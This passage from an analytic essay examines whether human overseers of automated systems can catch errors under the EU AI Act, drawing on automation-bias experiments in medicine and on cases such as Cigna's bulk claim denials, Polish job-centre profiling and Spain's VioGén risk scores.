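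They also object that Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect the bias. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention it. They suggest reading the two articles together, so that the "competence, training and authority" the deployer must ensure include what staff need to resist the bias. They call this interpretation plausible, and it would apply to the manager with the Friday list if her practice made staff more deferential to the system.

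A single wrong confirmation rarely proves automation bias, because the caseworker may have read the payslip and misjudged it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on experts who examine records such as time stamps. Ninety confirmations at four seconds each would be quite strong evidence of automation bias.

People sometimes disagree about what the overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider has promised that no minority group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which breaks the provider's promise. But EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. If the overseer accepts the list, a court cannot easily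 blame automation bias without first deciding whether the list was unfair.

The Act mentions over-reliance on AI but not the opposite tendency to distrust it, so a provider might design its screens to encourage overrides. Caseworkers would then reject correct flags, and the office would keep paying people who are cheating. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may be meant to allow such mistakes so that people continue to make the decisions.

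They defend the vague wording on the grounds that psychologists are still working out what causes and reduces automation bias, and that one set of measures for every use would miss important differences between settings. They also argue that the word "effectively" already requires more than critics allow, because a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not shown that anyone can effectively oversee its system. This argument is persuasive against a provider that has tested nothing, but it gives an authority no basis for treating six rescued claimants differently from eight.

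### The standards and guidelines so far

Part of that line may come from technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one of these standards, authorities presume that it has met the matching legal requirement. This presumption of conformity begins only when the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional, temporary measures to speed up the work. According to Data Protection Report, three drafts were open for comment in May 2026 and most of the others were still in preparation.

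The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 offer little help with oversight. The legal newsletter datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they cover only whether a system is high-risk, not how to comply if it is. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would add guidelines on the obligations.

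A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026, and the German standards institute, DIN, took comments on it until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more specific than Article 14. It has sections on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. For biometric matches, it has sections on technically preventing the use of unreviewed results and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. It also lists testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it, which suggests that a provider relying on the standard may need more than a notice in the manual. It has no heading about reprisals against staff who override the system.

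## Whether the overseer notices the error

The caseworker can save the cleaner's rent only if she realises that he was wrongly flagged. Much of the evidence on whether overseers notice such errors comes from medicine, where researchers can check a diagnosis against surgical findings or the judgement of an expert panel. A benefits office may never learn which of the flags it confirmed were wrong.

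### Errors of commission and omission

Research on automation bias began in aviation and later spread to medicine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes an early definition by Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission.

A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as the caseworker does if she confirms the cleaner's flag. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not report it. Suppose she also pays out ordinary claims, and one arrives with a forged payslip but no flag. If she pays it without opening the payslip because the software usually catches forgeries, she has treated the missing flag as proof that the claim is honest. Omissions are harder to guard against because nothing on her screen prompts her to check.

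The usual explanation for missed errors is that people put in less effort when a system gives them an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites the view of Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. The article also describes a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that in 2004 research on mammograms, experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

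An overseer can confirm a wrong flag out of self-doubt as well as laziness. The caseworker might confirm the cleaner's flag without opening the payslip, or she might open it, correctly conclude that he is honest, and then give up her own view because the system disagrees. The office's log records the same click in both cases, but requiring her to open the payslip would not address her self-doubt.

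### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the fault lies largely in the job that automation leaves to the operator. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer handled the routine work and an operator stood by. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator gets the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. The operator also has to watch the computer through long stretches when almost nothing happens, which even highly motivated people do badly.

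When the computer fails, the operator has to take over work that she no longer practises. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the sense of how the process normally behaves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

Something similar could happen in the benefits office. Before the office bought the fraud system, the caseworker read dozens of payslips a day, most of them ordinary, and learned how employers pay people. A colleague who joined last year has seen only the payslips of people the software flagged.

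A better system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. If ten of the caseworker's ninety daily flags are wrong, she gets a wrong one about every 45 minutes and has a reason to stay alert. If the provider improves the system until only one flag in 900 is wrong, she gets a wrong one every ten working days, after checking hundreds of correct flags. The provider will probably also have fixed the crude mistakes first, so the remaining ones will look much like real fraud.

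She would also have good reason to doubt herself. If she alone judges 95 percent of claims correctly, the system judges 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 14 claims in 100, and she will be right on about two-thirds of those. If the system improves to 99 percent, they will disagree on about six claims in 100, and she will be right on only one of the six. She would then make fewer mistakes by always deferring to the system than by always trusting herself, but if she always deferred, she would never catch an error. To do better than that, she needs evidence about which disagreements to take seriously, such as a payslip that shows the reason for the double wage. Real mistakes are seldom independent, because a confusing claim is likely to confuse both her and the software, and this makes her an even weaker check.

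Bauer (2026) puts the point more strongly in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, writing that the capability to override "decays precisely when the system is good". Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, uses this as a premise in an economic model of liability and does not test it. The experiments only partly support it.

### Three experiments with doctors

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product but was in fact a simulation. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

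When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent, and for very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Those errors were scattered among good suggestions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, instead studied a system that works well at first and then breaks down. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited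 its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also did not match the audio, a further hint that something had broken.

Participants classified 81 percent of the first ten sounds correctly and 58 percent of the last ten. The system's advice on the last ten was always wrong, so participants overrode 58 percent of its errors. Tossing a coin would have averaged 50 percent. Anyone who realised what had happened could have got all ten right by answering the opposite of the system's advice.

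The sounds had not become harder. Half of the participants also gave an answer before seeing the advice, and these unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the session. As the system got worse, participants who saw its advice did better than the system alone but worse than people without any advice. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the number rose to 18.

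An earlier study of knee scans gives a more favourable picture. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for a torn ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI advice and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The clinicians' accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it. They still made 290 errors in their 8,000 readings with advice. Wang and colleagues classed 132 of these errors, or 45.5 percent, as automation bias, which they defined as a clinician being right without the AI but wrong after it gave a wrong diagnosis.

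Bauer cites the 45.5 percent as an example of how the AI Act's demand for awareness of automation bias fails in practice. But the figure is a share of the errors that remained after the AI's advice, which had already corrected most of the clinicians' original errors. The same clinicians made about 1,000 errors without advice. Correct advice turned 833 wrong diagnoses into right ones, while wrong advice did the reverse 132 times.

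Wang and colleagues also reported how often clinicians caught the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in about 9 percent of the readings. On those scans, the clinicians were right about 77 percent of the time without advice and 67 percent with it, so the bad advice did mislead them in some cases. Two of the authors worked for a medical AI company and developed the model, so a repeat of the study by an independent team would be useful.

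### Whether the skill fades

Bainbridge's claim that people lose the skills they need to take over is harder to test, because the loss may take months to appear. One useful case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors can catch what the software misses only if they can find adenomas without its marks, so how well they work without the software is a reasonable measure of how well they could oversee it.

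*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. After introducing the AI, the centres used it on some days and not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 percent of 648 after.

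A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that using AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If the software never failed, a clinic might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill, but Bainbridge's operator is there in case it does fail.

The Polish result calls for caution because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Three months also seems a short time for decades of skill to fade. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark to appear, and could perhaps unlearn that habit just as fast.

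Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate did not change significantly (28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent). For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, that last figure was no better than the first, so the software helped these doctors while they used it but had no measurable lasting effect on their skill.

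The two findings may be compatible. The Norwegian study ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not have shown whether doctors had started missing more small ones. Its figures are also consistent with a modest loss: among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software had gone could plausibly have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher than at the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results for trainees who had learned with such software, though it studied only six doctors. For now, skill loss through AI is a plausible risk supported by one worrying study. A benefits office could check whether its own staff were losing skill by having them judge a batch of claims each year without the score.

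### Explanations

Researchers and regulators have proposed many remedies for automation bias, but have recommended them more often than tested them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps the review literature, found that reviews generally present remedies as design principles and do not pool evidence on whether they work. Two of the reviews recommend keeping a human in the loop, which relies on the person who has the bias to correct for it. Individual experiments have tested some remedies, with mixed results.

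An explanation is supposed to let the overseer judge the reasoning behind an output as well as the output itself. If the screen shows that the cleaner's score of 87 is based on two wage payments in April, the caseworker can see what went wrong. This works only if the explanation shows the error and she knows enough about wages to recognise it. The message "income pattern inconsistent with declared hours" would sound sensible but wouldn't help her find the error.

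In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested how explanations of an AI model's predictions affect clinicians' accuracy. They gave clinicians descriptions of patients and predictions from an AI imaging model. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, systematically biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points. Accuracy improved by over four points when a standard model's predictions came with explanations.

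The difference between 11 and 9 points could be due to chance. Suman Pal, a hospital physician who did not take part in the study, said in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. In this test, explanations did little to help clinicians when the model was wrong, which was when they most needed help.

Fluent explanations might even do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that generative models could make automation bias more likely, because they can sound more confident than their output warrants. The review found no study that had tested this directly, but the effect seems likely enough to matter for an office that replaces the bare score of 87 with a well-written paragraph about why the cleaner is probably cheating.

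### Confidence scores, warnings and withheld advice

A confidence score should direct the overseer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The caseworker could pass quickly over flags marked 99 percent and spend her time on those marked 60. This works only if the scores match how often the flags are correct, and it will not help her catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. If the fraud software has always treated double wages as concealed income, it may give the cleaner's flag a high score.

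Wang and colleagues gave their clinicians sensible confidence scores. They divided the model's outputs into nine ranges, worked out how often the AI had been right in each range on more than 2,000 earlier scans, and displayed that percentage with a coloured bar. Before the test, they also showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low.

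The clinicians nevertheless made mistakes most often when the display showed a confidence of only 25 percent. Diagnoses with that confidence had been wrong three times out of four on the earlier scans, yet some clinicians still abandoned their own correct view for one. These were presumably also the hardest scans, on which people are least sure of themselves.

The study had no group that went without the warnings, so they may have helped somewhat. But they did not make the clinicians aware of their own bias. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One said that its mistakes were obvious. This is a problem for a provider that hopes to satisfy the AI Act with a notice in the manual, because these clinicians knew that the AI made mistakes and still did not notice when it misled them.

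If people follow advice that they know to be weak, the system could withhold it. Wang and colleagues calculated, without testing this with clinicians, what would have happened if the AI had given no advice on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead than to help. Cases in which it misled a clinician would have fallen by 41.7 percent, and cases in which it corrected one by only 3.2 percent. Total errors would have fallen from 290 to 265. This modest gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the 16 scans with a model built on the same clinicians' answers.

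Withholding an AI's predictions can also do harm. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding poor predictions helps when the person is better at the task than the AI, but showing all predictions works better when the AI is better. An office would have to know how good its caseworkers are before deciding what to hide from them. It would also have to tell them what a missing prediction means, or they might assume the claim is fine and make an error of omission.

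### Forming a view first

If the caseworker read the payslip and wrote down her own judgement before the score appeared, the score could not influence her reading of the payslip. Psychologists call such a step cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they get the answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights seemed to want something like this when it asked for reviewers whose view the system has not already shaped.

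Schlicker and colleagues expected the same in their heart-sound trial. They randomly assigned half the participants to classify each sound before seeing the advice, then let them revise their answer. The other half saw the advice first. The two groups did about equally well over the whole session. On the last ten sounds, when all the advice was wrong, the participants who classified first got 52 percent right, while those who saw the advice first got 65 percent right.

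The people who formed a view before seeing the AI's advice had examined the evidence, and their unaided answers were as accurate at the end of the session as at the start. But they kept changing correct answers to match wrong advice. Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Based on exploratory analysis, Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. If they are right, asking people to answer first can backfire, because they then see each disagreement with the AI as another mistake of their own.

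One trial with 24 people in each group is not conclusive, and the lower score on the last ten sounds may not recur elsewhere. Schlicker and colleagues point out that the step also gives people practice in making their own assessments, which could protect them from the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, though it adds time to each case.

A second step might deal with the self-doubt. When the caseworker's first judgement and the score conflict, the software could send the claim to a colleague who has seen neither. The colleague's view would give her a reason, independent of the system, to keep or change her judgement. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this.

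### What overseers ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who had just overseen a system what would have helped them. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, and were given a sample solution and the points the AI had awarded.

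Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check selectively, for example by concentrating on borderline grades, or by learning where the AI was weak and looking for points it should not have awarded. They also wanted a clear explanation of their role, some understanding of how the AI reached its grades, work that made a real contribution, and contact with other overseers.

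The workshops covered what overseers want, and people do not necessarily catch more errors with a screen they like. Still, overseers' wish to know a system's weaknesses is consistent with the rest of the evidence. A general warning that the fraud software can be wrong gives the caseworker no reason to doubt any particular flag. If she knows that the software misreads two wages paid in one month, she has a reason to check the cleaner's payslip and then to trust her own reading over the score. However, this knowledge does not prepare her for errors that nobody has discovered yet.

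### What separates good results from bad ones

These experiments differ from real work. A doctor can take a history, order another test or ask a colleague, while the participants in the heart-sound trial had little more than a recording and a picture of it. A hospital would stop using software that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, as the simulated product was. It is also unusual for a system's accuracy to fall from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases.

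Schlicker and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that real work also brings fatigue, time pressure and competing demands, and that real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, all of which should make errors harder to notice. People who overlook a sudden, complete breakdown also seem unlikely to spot a gradual decline. However, participants had only ten sounds at each level of reliability, and in the procedure as described nobody told them the right answers. A physician who uses a system for a year and learns what happened to her patients has far more evidence for judging its reliability.

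Automation bias also appears outside the laboratory and outside medicine. The wrong electrocardiogram readings led to unnecessary drugs, and the Polish doctors were examining real patients. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the system's suggestions affected the quality of their decisions. It concluded that both the technology and the organisation around it need attention.

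The experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but a few differences probably explain why the clinicians in the knee study caught so many errors. One is that they were already good at the task. Without help, they were correct about three-quarters of the time even on the scans that the AI got wrong. The specialists among them, who scored 96.5 percent unaided, were the hardest to mislead, just as the very experienced radiologists were the best at resisting bad advice on mammograms.

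With each scan, they also saw the patient's medical history and physical examination results, so they could weigh the AI's diagnosis against independent evidence. The caseworker who has the payslip is in a similar position. The caseworker who has only the score of 87 is worse off than the participants in the heart-sound trial, who could at least listen to the heart.

People's beliefs about the system probably mattered too. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and the heart-sound participants had in mind a figure of 96 percent that was soon out of date. The knee clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand and could see how reliable each diagnosis was, although that did not protect all of them.

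Overseers also need to find out whether their decisions were right to learn when to trust their own judgment over the system's. In the benefits office, an auditor may well tell the caseworker if she rejects a flag on a claimant who was cheating, but if she wrongly confirms the flag on the cleaner and he does not appeal, she will go on believing that she stopped a fraud.

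## Whether the overseer has the time and authority to override

Suppose the caseworker suspects that the cleaner's flag is wrong. To check, she would have to open the March payslip and perhaps ring the employer. Rejecting the flag would then require a written explanation, whereas confirming it takes one click. Even an overseer who notices an error may let it through because she has no time to pursue it or expects trouble if she does.

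### The arithmetic of time

In a seven-hour day, an overseer has 8.4 minutes per case if she reviews 50 cases and about 50 seconds if she reviews 500. Both figures are upper limits because they leave out breaks, phone calls and slow software. She can probably read a payslip and compare it with the claim in eight minutes, but in 50 seconds she can read little more than the system's own summary, which she is supposed to be checking.

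Confirming a flag can take much less time than checking it properly, so the average time available per flag doesn't show how many an overseer can check. For example, a caseworker might have 450 minutes to review ninety flags. If glancing at a flag and confirming it takes one minute, and a proper check with a phone call and a note takes 15, she can check 25 flags properly and glance at the other 65. If ten of the ninety are wrong and she picks the 25 at random, she will properly check about three of the ten on average. Checking all ninety properly would take 22.5 hours, which would require three caseworkers.

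The office decides how many people to employ before any flag reaches her, and that decision therefore limits how many errors she can correct. The office also has a motive to employ few people. The ICO observes in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers' automated recruitment tools necessarily reduce human involvement because their purpose is to save labour. A thorough review uses up some of the labour the buyer hoped to save.

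### Cigna's bulk denials

Insurance rules in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor is expected to look at the patient's records and may approve the claim. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each bill with a list of conditions for which Cigna considered the test or treatment acceptable. Doctors then signed the denials for mismatches in batches, which one former Cigna doctor said "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

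Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At 8.4 minutes each, they would take 42,000 hours, or about 143 doctors doing nothing else for the two months. Even at 50 seconds each, Cigna would have needed 14 doctors. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that period. If she had spent 42 full working days on nothing else, she would have had less than nine seconds for each claim.

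Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the process, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases. ProPublica does not report that anyone was punished for being slow, so the scorecard doesn't prove that management penalised careful doctors.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In July 2023 it publicly defended the process, which it calls PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis" (Cigna, 2023). According to Cigna, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, involves no AI, and pays 94 percent of the claims it handles automatically. Cigna also says that patients have already had their treatment, that doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected code, and that medical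 directors have no incentive to deny claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that unmatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

These points help in judging how much harm the process did, but not much in judging the oversight, because the software approved the 94 percent of claims and the dispute is about the doctors' review of the rest. The limit of 50 fits the former doctor's account quite well. Cigna's list of facts includes no review time to compare with the 1.2 seconds.

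A doctor is required because a list of codes may not fit the patient. This weakens a better defence of hasty reviews, that the task hardly needs a doctor because software can reliably tell whether a code is on the list. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and on appeal another of its doctors upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Appeals do not make up for hasty reviews when few patients appeal, and one Cigna document estimated that only 5 percent would.

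Patients have also sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to go ahead, on the claim that Cigna had broken plan terms by entrusting decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm, as MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025) reported. The judge has not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not bring that claim, because Cigna had produced evidence that their bills never went through PxDx and they had no evidence to the contrary. Like Uber's drivers in Amsterdam, these patients could see what the company had decided but not how.

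### Applicants whom nobody looks at

Overseers who cannot review everything tend to review what is useful to their employer. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers generally told the regulator that they required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand, so in principle a manager could still choose someone the tool had marked down.

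The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Its case study describes a tool that marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, so some applicants are judged by their score alone. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked on each one.

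The manager is behaving sensibly from his own point of view. He has 500 applicants for ten interview slots, so he needs only ten good people. He loses little if an eleventh is among the applicants marked red, and nobody will tell him that he rejected someone excellent. Reading every application for 8.4 minutes would take him ten working days.

The ICO's evidence is limited because the employers volunteered, the exercise was not an audit, and the report's main findings refer to "many" employers without giving a count. Volunteers may well be more confident in their practices than other employers, whose practices could be worse. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites more favourable government research, in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 percent reported no oversight at all. However,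 the employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said that they checked. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO now expects employers to either give every candidate a meaningful review or treat the decisions as automated and offer the legal safeguards. For an employer with 500 applicants and one hiring manager, treating the decisions as automated is probably more honest.

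### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Poland's job centres used a profiling tool on one person at a time, during an interview, so time alone does not explain what happened there. The tool scored 24 details about each unemployed person, such as age, disability and the main obstacle to finding work, and assigned one of three profiles. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 percent of people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. People in the third were shut out of most training and job programmes, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that they could not appeal.

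The rules let clerks change the profile, but they did so in just under 1% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Accepting a profile required no extra step, whereas a clerk who changed one had to type a justification, and the software recorded the change. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low figure to lack of time and clerks' fear of repercussions from their supervisors.

A rough calculation shows that such an incentive can favor confirming a flag even when the overseer thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose the benefits office reprimands its caseworker equally for stopping an honest claimant's money and for paying a cheat. Auditors examine half of the flags she rejects and catch every cheat among them. They never examine the flags she confirms, so a wrong confirmation comes to light only if the claimant appeals, and one in twenty does, the share that Cigna expected. If she is 80 percent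 sure that a flag is wrong, rejecting it carries a 10 percent risk of a reprimand (a 20 percent chance of being mistaken, times one half), while confirming it carries a 4 percent risk (80 percent times one twentieth).

A caseworker who cared only about her record would therefore confirm a flag she believed to be wrong unless she was at least 91 percent sure, and the time needed to write a justification would raise that threshold. If the auditors also examined half of her confirmations, the threshold would fall to about 49 percent. Most caseworkers do care about claimants, so few will follow this calculation exactly, but they all face the same pressure to confirm flags.

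Offices have good reason to ask for justifications, since a caseworker could otherwise move her friends into a better profile or keep out people she dislikes. The problem is asking only when she disagrees with the system. Asking for a reason every time would be fair, but writing ninety of them at two minutes each would take her three hours. The office could instead ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, including those where she agreed with the system.

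### Why front-line staff comply or resist

Polish clerks responded to these pressures in different ways. Niklas describes research in which many treated the computer as the real decision-maker, while others used the profile as part of a broader assessment. Some fitted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. If they did this by choosing suitable answers from the interview's fixed menus (the question about obstacles to work offered 22), the software would have recorded no override. The official figure of one in 100 may therefore understate how often clerks determined the profile themselves.

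Such workarounds help some people, but the ministry would see that staff hardly ever corrected the tool and would have less reason to fix it. An unemployed person's chances would also depend on which clerk she met.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, argues that earlier research had concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. It groups the influences on clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The compulsory text box fits fairly clearly under technology, and the feared supervisor under organisation. Professionalism might cover whether a clerk regards assessing people as her own job or thinks the computer now does it. Training about automation bias would not remove either the text box or the supervisor.

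Two former Cigna doctors also described a conflict with their professional standards, telling ProPublica that the process was unfair to patients and that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information about the patient. One called the work "very frustrating". Only a few former employees gave these views, all anonymously, and colleagues who were content with the process had less reason to talk to a reporter.

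A clerk may also comply because overriding the profile would probably not get the unemployed person any help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that in 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on an active programme. A clerk who moved someone out of the third profile would have had to justify the change to her supervisor, and if places stayed that scarce, the person could then apply for help but would probably not get it.

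Clerks were reluctant to use their authority to override the Polish government's profiling tool. The government eventually acknowledged problems with the tool and said it would change it. It withdrew profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data protection standards.

### What a 95 percent agreement rate can mean

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system produces a risk score. The score determines the woman's protection, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest level to an alarm button at the highest. Officers may raise the score if they see a greater danger. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept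 the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Officials later gave about the same figure to the New York Times, in a report that The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

The research foundation Eticas concludes in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, sees this reliance as a sign of earned trust. He told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it significantly reduces the bias in their own judgement.

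Spain's Interior Ministry dismissed the Eticas audit as lacking academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million assessments, according to an elDiario.es report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. This is a fair objection to generalising from the interviews. It does not apply to the 95 percent figure, which came from an earlier study and from officials. The ministry could have supplied better evidence, but it had turned down Eticas's offers of a free internal audit.

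The Star reports a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom had scores of negligible or low risk. A low score did not mean that a woman was safe. But if most women receive low scores, many of the killings will fall in that group even when the scores are useful. The count also doesn't show what the officers knew. Blaming them for not raising a score would require finding something in the file that should have alarmed them at the time.

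The agreement rate alone cannot show whether officers catch the system's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, two police stations each assess 100 women, and officers at each station raise the system's risk score in five cases, so both report 95 percent agreement. At the first station, the system underestimated the danger five times, and the officers corrected all five scores. At the second, it underestimated the danger 20 times and the officers corrected five, so 15 women went home with too little protection.

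It is more informative to check whether officers override the score less often when they are under more pressure. According to its text in the AI Incident Database, Eticas found that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. The danger to women does not fall when a station is busy, so if the finding holds, some women are missing out on protection because of officers' workload. Raising a score also commits the police to more work, which may discourage officers who are already stretched. The evidence is thin, since Eticas says its sample was not representative, but the ministry could examine the same question in its own records.

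In some cases, one fact is enough to show that agreement with a system is not evidence of its quality. At 1.2 seconds per claim, no doctor can have read a file, however good the software was. In the Polish job centres where managers forbade overrides, staff had to accept the profiles whether or not they were accurate. The benefits office could compare the caseworker's quiet days with her busy ones. If she rejects eight of her ninety flags when a colleague takes the phone calls, and two when she is alone, the system has probably not improved in between. Unless the flags themselves differ, about six claimants lose their money on a busy day because she had no time to stop it.

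## Whether overrides make decisions better

An overseer with the time and authority to override a system will sometimes overturn a correct output. The caseworker prevents a mistake when she rejects the cleaner's flag, but she makes one if she rejects the flag on a claimant who is hiding income. Her overrides improve the office's accuracy only if she prevents more mistakes than she makes.

### Counting corrections and new mistakes

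Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she overturns. After her review, the remaining mistakes are the wrong outputs she missed plus the right ones she spoiled:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

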